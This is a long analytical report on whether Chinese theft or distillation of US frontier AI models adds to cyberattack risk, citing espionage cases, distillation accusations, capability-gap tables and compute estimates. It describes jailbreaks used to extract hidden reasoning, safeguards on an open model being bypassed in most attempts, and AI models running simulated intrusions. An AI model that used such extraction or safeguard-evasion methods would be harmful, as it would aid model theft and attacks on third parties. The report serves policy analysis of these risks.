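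The files Ding took described the supercomputers Google uses to train its models, including the company's own AI chips, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The software fits RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight reasonably well, but the chip designs don't, because RAND counts computing hardware separately. The files covered the machines used for training more than the training itself, so they would have been most useful to someone building a large data centre.

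Ding seems to have wanted to do that. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make him chief technology officer a few months after he began copying files. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google several times so that he would appear to be in the office.

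In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

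In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld his seven theft convictions. He had ruled earlier in the case, Courthouse News reported, that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found they had not done so. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no trial evidence tying Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state. The evidence suggested that by late 2023, when he applied to a state-backed talent programme, Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government, but the espionage counts covered May 2022 to April 2023.

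On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal.

In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It alleged that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as replying that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

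So far the US government has proved that Ding stole from Google, but not that he did it for China. This weakens the claim in Mahmood's brief, made before the acquittal, that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. It is also unclear whether anyone in China benefited. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The lawyer had an obvious interest in saying so, but the sanctions announcement does not identify any system in China that Zhisuan built from Google's designs either.

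The case is still good evidence that this kind of theft is possible. One employee copied confidential files for almost a year without special tools, at a company with far more security staff than most. An intelligence service that recruited someone with the same access could expect to do at least as well.

### Hackers looking for AI research

Hackers have also targeted AI research, although most of the known victims are not frontier developers. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, June 2026) describes a campaign against North American medical, academic and military research institutions by a group that Google calls UNC6508. The group got in through REDCap, a web platform that researchers use for databases and surveys, and installed its own malware to steal login details. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North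 American research institutions via REDCap servers* dates the activity from September 2023 to at least November 2025, and the group stayed in victims' networks undetected for more than a year.

Google has "high confidence" that UNC6508 carried out these intrusions, based on shared infrastructure, the same malware and the choice of targets, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*. It is less sure who is behind UNC6508. UNC stands for "uncategorised", Google's label for activity it has not yet matched to a known group. Google calls UNC6508 China-linked and says the group's priorities align with those of past Chinese state espionage. This is reasonable evidence of a link to Beijing, but far from enough to identify an agency.

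AI was only one of the group's interests. Patrick Whitsell, one of the report's authors, told Cybersecurity Dive that the group was after medical research, US defence strategy and advanced technology such as autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles. This seems more like broad intelligence gathering for the military than a search for OpenAI's training methods. The main concern for a frontier developer is how long the group went unnoticed.

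The hacking group TA419 has sent phishing emails to AI policy specialists. These specialists usually know more about what governments and companies plan to do than about how to train a model, so the emails are weak evidence that the group is looking for training techniques.

In its general threat reports, Google said in February 2026 that it had not observed state hackers attacking frontier models directly, but by September it was reporting wider theft of AI intellectual property. The February finding does not rule out the theft of techniques, because a spy can take those from researchers' email and code without attacking a model. Google also published its findings on UNC6508 almost three years after the first known intrusion, so a year with few public reports of theft may be one that nobody has investigated yet.

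### Whether secrets last long enough to matter

Even if China can steal techniques, those techniques may not stay secret long enough for the theft to matter. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and rivals working on the same problem often find the same answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months later. If that four-month gap is typical, theft gives China techniques only a few months sooner than it would have had them anyway, and the second premise fails for techniques.

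R1 is an imperfect example because US agencies have accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, and RAND doesn't estimate how long a typical technique stays secret. But the objection is strong against a single theft of one idea, and plenty of evidence from the field's history supports it.

A stolen technique loses value once competitors rediscover it, but a spy who stays in place can keep supplying new ones. If competitors always rediscovered a technique after six months, an agency with a permanent source inside the leading developer would stay six months ahead of them. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, this lead would cut the agency's computing needs by about 40% for as long as the access lasted. That would be valuable to a country short of advanced chips, though it would not decide a contest by itself.

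Even when an idea is public, turning it into a working system still takes work. Competitors quickly learned that a model should reason before it answers, but they still had to write the code, choose the data and find out which variations fail. A thief who copies a complete pipeline and the records of failed experiments can skip much of this work.

A six-month lead is also worth more when the field moves faster. If AI systems accelerate research until the need for computing power halves every four months, the same lead would reduce that need by about 65%.

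## Distillation and how it differs from theft

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on answers from another, the teacher. Much of it is permitted. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly distilled American models in huge volumes, using fake accounts and breaking the owners' rules.

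### How a student learns from a teacher

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The Straits Times published the Reuters report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

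In this kind of training the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the developer's software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gave to that token. L falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

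Patterns that recur in the answers therefore carry over well. These include formats, ways of breaking a problem into steps, coding habits, and the order in which a model calls its tools. Reasoning carries over better if the student trains on the teacher's intermediate steps (its chain of thought) as well as its conclusions. Many American developers hide those steps for this reason, and distillers try to get the model to reveal or reconstruct them.

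The formula also explains two of the limits. It covers only questions someone asked, so a skill that nobody elicited doesn't transfer unless it develops from something more general. L is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including its mistakes, so pure imitation gives the student no way to surpass the teacher.

Developers can partly get around the second limit by discarding wrong answers, combining several teachers, or using the teacher as a grader. In the grading approach, which CNAS describes as one of four main methods, the student attempts a problem, the teacher judges the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more likely. Because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, a student could in principle learn to solve problems that its teacher can grade but not solve.

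Someone who steals the weights has none of these limits and gets every ability in the model, including those nobody has discovered yet.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies sought Claude's abilities in coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out long tasks). It also said DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and had it write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

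Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and request metadata, which it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it caught MiniMax during its campaign and saw the company switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The claims are detailed, but Anthropic described its records without publishing them. It also competes with the accused companies, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of a House committee, according to Defense One (2026).

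It is hard to tell how much the data helped. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 needed an estimated 6.4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. A third of the Claude data would be only 8 to 21 times as much, though CNAS concludes that even a third would be larger by "orders of magnitude".

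DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than it used to fine-tune R1, whereas MiniMax collected well over 100 billion. Anthropic's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, although DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to government departments that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said these campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But he named no companies, and his only evidence was a statement, quoted by PC Gamer, that the government had "information indicating"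 the campaigns. He also said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

The joint advisory of 8 September from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, numbered AA26-251A, went much further. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the claims about each company:

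| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agentic functions |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agentic work for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training data for its M2 model |
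| StepFun | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

This is the most specific public evidence so far, but some of it needs careful reading. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, and the models they listed include GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so GPT-5's answers could have improved only later versions of DeepSeek's models, not the original R1 that alarmed Washington.

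The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is also a judgment that outsiders have not been able to test. CNAS, which favours strong action, explains that a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation of those skills could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by developers concentrating on the skills that customers pay for. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

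### What the agencies recommend

The agencies' first recommendation is better detection. Help Net Security lists the warning signs, including accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. The agencies also want developers to verify customers' identities more strictly and to train models to resist jailbreaks.

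The agencies' second recommendation is to make the answers less useful to a distiller. A developer could shorten the reasoning it gives to a suspicious account, vary the style of its answers, reach the same correct answer by different routes, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling its owner. It could also add controlled noise to the model's outputs, a technique called differential privacy, though too much noise makes the model worse for everyone. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any of these changes.

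The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing it. A company whose programmers share accounts and work in shifts could easily look like a distiller. The measure may also be less effective against real distillers than the agencies hope. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the agencies' own description of distillers who check the quality of answers to spot such countermeasures.

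The third recommendation is for companies to share what they see, because distillers spread their requests across many providers. One obstacle is that customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises them not to show their questions or the answers to the model's developer. Anthropic may then be unable to see a campaign against its own model. SecureWorld criticises the agencies for not saying who should organise the sharing or what legal protection companies would have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate against distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

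### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique common among developers worldwide, and said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. The ministry accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry has credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance.

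Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* gives a longer version of the statement, with two further arguments. The first is that American companies have a double standard, because their own research reports disclose that they distilled Chinese models. But the developers of those models had released them openly for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude at all. The second is that American companies abuse their market power by writing unfair geographic restrictions into their user agreements. This argument is closer to the real disagreement, which is whether a company may decide who can buy its model's answers and what they do with them. The ministry did not address the alleged fake accounts.

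Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

### Whether it counts as theft

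Distillation is not illegal in itself. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that it is a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It considers charges of unauthorised access a better fit, because the companies allegedly used false credentials.

The companies allegedly did three things that differ in how closely they resemble theft. Training a rival model on paid-for answers breaks a contract, but the developer chose to sell those answers and still has everything it had before. Inventing customers to get around a ban on Chinese buyers is closer to fraud. Tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer hides comes closest to stealing a secret. "Theft" is therefore a fair description of some of this conduct but a poor one for distillation as a whole.

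CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" rather than "theft", and defines it as large-scale unauthorised extraction to build models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that used fake accounts in the same way to build its own models would fall outside this definition. That is reasonable in a paper about national security, but the label then depends partly on who does the distilling.

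Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and media organisations are suing the developers for allegedly training on their work illegally. This makes the developers less sympathetic, but it does not affect whether a distilled model would be dangerous.

### Whether the state is behind it

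The agencies judge that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, but that knowledge alone does not make the companies state actors. If it did, any questionable business practice that a government tolerated would count as state action. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present their judgment as an inference and offer no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns.

The documents that Reuters reviewed are consistent with this more cautious reading. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for industrial use, but the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which they would have less reason to ask if they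 were acting on orders.

But the state can benefit from the distillation without commissioning it. Just Security reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, has documented dozens of contracts in which the PLA bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Several of the six also publish their models' weights, so an intelligence agency doesn't need to buy them.

### How much hacking skill comes across

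None of the skills in the table above is hacking. Anthropic did not accuse anyone of distilling attack techniques, and neither did the three agencies in the published summaries of their advisory. WaterISAC, which shares threat warnings among American water utilities, told members in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the advisory was outside their usual operational concerns. In its announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA makes the indirect argument that better Chinese models in general will strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattack.

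It is hard to distil hacking ability from a model that refuses advanced hacking requests, because its refusals contain no hacking techniques and a student model trained on them would learn to refuse as well. A distiller could try jailbreaks, but the ones the agencies described in detail were for extracting reasoning. Distillers also can't query a model that its developer shares only with selected customers, unless they gain access to one of those customers' accounts. The abilities that developers guard most closely should therefore be the hardest to distil.

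However, hacking draws heavily on skills that models readily demonstrate. A model that can follow data through a large program and repair a flaw has learned much of what it needs to find flaws in other people's programs. A developer with a strong coding model can then train it to attack practice systems without help from an American model, because software can check automatically whether each attempt worked. The distilled model is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, because a distiller has no reason to copy them.

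GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model whose hacking abilities Anthropic compares to those of Mythos, may be an example. The accusations don't establish that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on the data it allegedly distilled. If it did, the model's hacking skill may have grown out of general reasoning learned from that data, some of the skill may have come directly from GPT-5.5's answers, or Z.ai may have developed it separately. In all three cases, Z.ai would have reached that level without Mythos's weights and, as far as the public accusations go, without Mythos's answers.

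The evidence best supports the modest claim that distillation can help Chinese companies build strong general models for coding and long tasks, which state hackers could then adapt for attacks. No public evidence shows that distillation has transferred an attack skill that an American developer was withholding.

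## What stolen technology would add to what China has

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic puts in the same class for hacking. If Anthropic is right, stealing the weights of Mythos Preview when it was announced would have gained China less than five months. Premise 2 therefore depends on how far China lags, and on what an attacker could do with a lead of that length.

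### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by counting the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that scored as well. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The best open models were Chinese, and since January they had been four months behind on average on an index that combines many general tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months for October 2025, so there is no sign that the general gap is closing.

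The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found a wider gap for one Chinese model in its own tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models specifically on hacking for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The models attempted 70 short tasks that each needed a specific skill, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The newest measurement is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for which Barry scored GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking benchmarks in October. NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3 appears in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in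 controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Source | Chinese model | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 |
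| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap AISI reported had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to be catching up faster in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits this, matching the model's hacking ability to that of an American model four months older and its overall ability to that of one six months older.

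AISI warns against reading too much into its results. It treats the results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer networks. The networks also have no active defenders. The results apply only to hacking, and they don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April, which was among the largest AISI had recorded.

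In July, Chinese models still trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

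The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ on whether it has closed that gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. A four-month lag would put it level with Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, but a lag of six or seven months would put it level with American models from January or February, when no American company had announced anything as good as Mythos Preview. The answer probably depends on which hacking skills the tests cover.

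### Chinese claims to match Mythos

In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws, and called it "China's version of Mythos". The company said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify either number, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* adds that there were no independent tests that would allow a comparison with Mythos.

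The other 97% may be real flaws that nobody had yet confirmed, but the total means little without knowing how serious the flaws are and how many are false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published a more useful number for Mythos, because it counts bugs that Mozilla had to accept as real before fixing them. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to the model, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly rate.

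Zhou himself put Chinese models 20 to 30% behind in basic capability. His company tries to make up the difference by combining a weaker model with automated tools and security experts' knowledge. This could work well for finding flaws without giving China a model as good as Mythos. Zhou sells security products and sits on China's top political advisory body, so he has commercial and political reasons to claim to have matched Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several other Chinese security companies have made similar claims.

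The evidence for GLM-5.3 is much better because outsiders could download and test it. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safety because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 on the same Chrome flaws that the British and American evaluators had used for Kimi K3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance.

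Anthropic has a policy interest in this result because it argues that models like GLM-5.3 need stronger safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in not announcing that a free product nearly matches its own. The bigger limitation is that the test covers only one component of one browser. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, and the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up with April's best American model at writing exploits but still be well behind September's best at completing whole attacks.

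### What a few months' lead is worth

A lead in months can be converted into the length of task that a model can do, measured by the time a human expert would need for it. If that length doubles every d months, a lead of m months multiplies it by

2^(m/d)

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model with a four-month lead could carry out attacks about 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. So if the best Chinese model could carry out an attack that takes an expert five hours, the stolen model could carry out one that takes an expert 9 to 14 hours.

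This estimate is rough, partly because the lag and the doubling time come from different sets of tasks. Lyptus Research measured both on the same 291 tasks and got 5.7 months for each, according to The Decoder, which would make a thief's advantage a factor of two. The best models have also beaten the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it. Chinese developers who stayed four to seven months behind the old trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, and a thief's advantage would have been a factor of five to eight. GLM-5.3 suggests they were quicker, at least at writing exploits.

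A gap in months also measures the time since an American model reached the same score, not the distance to the current American model. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Nobody could know how long a Chinese developer would take to gain those nine points until one had done so.

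An agency with plenty of chips may also be able to make up for an older model by letting it work for longer. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could do rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the gain from the seven-month lead in the example above. More tokens don't always make up the difference, though. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A thief could also give the stolen model more tokens.

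### What theft gives that waiting does not

A thief mainly gains a model that the developer has not released or sells only to selected customers. The table shows the gaps between release dates, so it leaves out the time before release, when a spy could already copy the model. But Chinese companies also finish their models before they publish them, so an agency that can ask Z.ai for an early copy is less far behind than the public figures suggest.

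The second gain is freedom from the developer's safeguards and monitoring. This is a large advantage over renting Claude through a fake account, but hardly any over using GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. Irregular encountered no refusals on its attack tasks.

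The third gain is time to exploit the flaws a new model can find before defenders fix them. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 flaws with it. A thief with the model in early April could have searched Firefox before Mozilla fixed those 423 bugs. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September had to look for bugs defenders had missed, or for users who had not updated.

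There are many such users, and a published fix can help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from the published fixes for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). In each case, they did so before Mozilla had shipped the fixes to users.

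A five-month lead therefore helps an attacker least against the targets that people worry about most, such as water companies. If a water company takes a year to install a fix, an attacker who waits five months for an open model will still find the flaw there. The lead matters more against a telephone company or a military network that installs fixes within days, because the attacker then needs flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

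### What a thief would still need

The number of chips that one copy of a stolen model needs is roughly

k = (P × b) / (M × u), rounded up

where P is the number of weights, b the bytes that each one takes up, M the memory of a chip and u the share of that memory available for weights. The table below assumes one byte per weight, 80 gigabytes per chip (as on Nvidia's H100), 70% of the memory for weights, and 10,000 chips with no other work to do. The two Chinese sizes are from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. American developers rarely disclose the size of their best models, so the other two are guesses at the range.

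| Size of model | Chips per copy | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 320 billion weights (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 6 | 1,666 |
| 700 billion (GLM-5.3) | 13 | 769 |
| 1 trillion | 18 | 555 |
| 5 trillion | 90 | 111 |

These figures count how many copies fit in memory. They don't account for how fast each copy runs, the wiring between chips, or breakdowns. They also understate how many attacks could run in parallel, since one copy can usually work on several tasks at once.

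The likely cost also suggests that a Chinese state agency could run a stolen model for a large hacking campaign. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at public prices. A thousand such attempts every day for a month would cost around $2.6 million. RAND allows $10 million for an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, which would cover these attempts even if the stolen model cost three times as much to run. American chip controls make computing power scarcer in China, but they are unlikely to stop a campaign of this size. They would be a much bigger obstacle if Beijing wanted the stolen model to do research for its whole AI industry.

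The thief also gets no engineering support. Engineers would have to write software that runs the model across many chips, connect the model to hacking tools, and fix whatever breaks. Companies such as Z.ai and 360 employ people who do this kind of work, so the lack of support would probably delay China by weeks rather than be a serious barrier.

The thief also does not get the next model, and the stolen model's lead over China's own models shrinks the longer the theft takes. The slow method described earlier, hiding compressed weights in ordinary text answers, would take about six months, and by then China might have a model just as good. To keep a lead, the thief would have to copy the weights quickly and steal each new version.

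### Whether open models make theft pointless

jyn.dev, a software developer's blog, argues that GLM-5.3 Flash already lets almost anyone with some savings run cyberattacks day and night with very little human involvement. The argument is stronger still for a government, which has more chips and better hackers than almost anyone. Stealing a closely guarded model could take a thousand people and years of work, and discovery would bring sanctions or worse. Downloading GLM-5.3 costs nothing and gives no warning to anybody. If most utilities run old software with known flaws, the free model is good enough for them, and an agency would do better to spend its money on chips and on people who understand power stations.

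The best argument that theft would still matter is that a lead of a few months can be decisive in a crisis. If Beijing planned to move against Taiwan, it could steal a new model shortly beforehand and use it before American defenders had finished fixing the vulnerabilities it could find. The benefit could also outlast the lead. Hackers who used the model to break into fifty networks in May might still be inside them in December, when everyone else had an equally good model.

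This answer depends heavily on timing. Suppose a crisis is equally likely to begin in any month of the next ten years, and China steals one model at a random moment and gains four to seven months. The chance that the crisis begins during those months is about 3 to 6% (4/120 to 7/120). Beijing could make that chance much higher by choosing when the crisis begins, or by keeping a spy in place who can copy every new model. Both are possible, but harder than a single lucky theft.

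The first view seems right today for a badly defended utility, where theft would add little. GLM-5.3 is available, and even the weaker Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Theft adds more against well-defended targets and just after a jump like the one in April 2026. Premise 2 is therefore true only for some targets in some months, a much narrower claim than the usual concern.

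Theft would look even less important if a Chinese model completed most of Irregular's scenarios within six months of GPT-6 Astra, or if investigators kept tracing attacks on utilities to open models and old flaws. It would look more important if the gap in hacking ability grew to a year or more, or if closed models regularly beat active defenders in tests where open models failed.

Chinese hackers' choice of model is also informative, since they can run GLM-5.3 without anyone watching. Infosecurity Magazine cites evidence that some have used DeepSeek's models to look for flaws. It also describes an October report by the security company TrendAI about a suspected Chinese hacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code, accessed through resellers, during a live intrusion. A hacker who accepts the risk that Anthropic will notice presumably thinks the American model is worth it, though habit or convenience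 could also explain the choice. Such evidence may remain scarce, since researchers could not tell which model the attackers had used in a recent AI-run campaign against organisations in Taiwan.

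## What AI can do in a cyberattack

An intrusion usually has five stages. During reconnaissance, attackers find out which machines, software and staff the target has. They then gain entry, for example through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier. From the first machine they spread to others, taking over accounts with more privileges. They also leave themselves a way back in (persistence) that still works after someone restarts a machine or changes a password. The last stage is the effect, such as copying data, wiping disks or interfering with equipment at a power station.

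Evidence about what AI adds to each stage of a cyberattack comes from controlled tests and from investigations of real attacks. The tests usually don't include defenders trying to stop the model, and investigators can study only the attacks that someone noticed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Evaluators used to rely on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. Real attackers have to combine dozens of such skills across many machines, so AISI built practice networks called cyber ranges.

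One of these is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. It would take an expert about 20 hours. A model starts with access to a company's network and has to copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model has standard hacking tools and works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.

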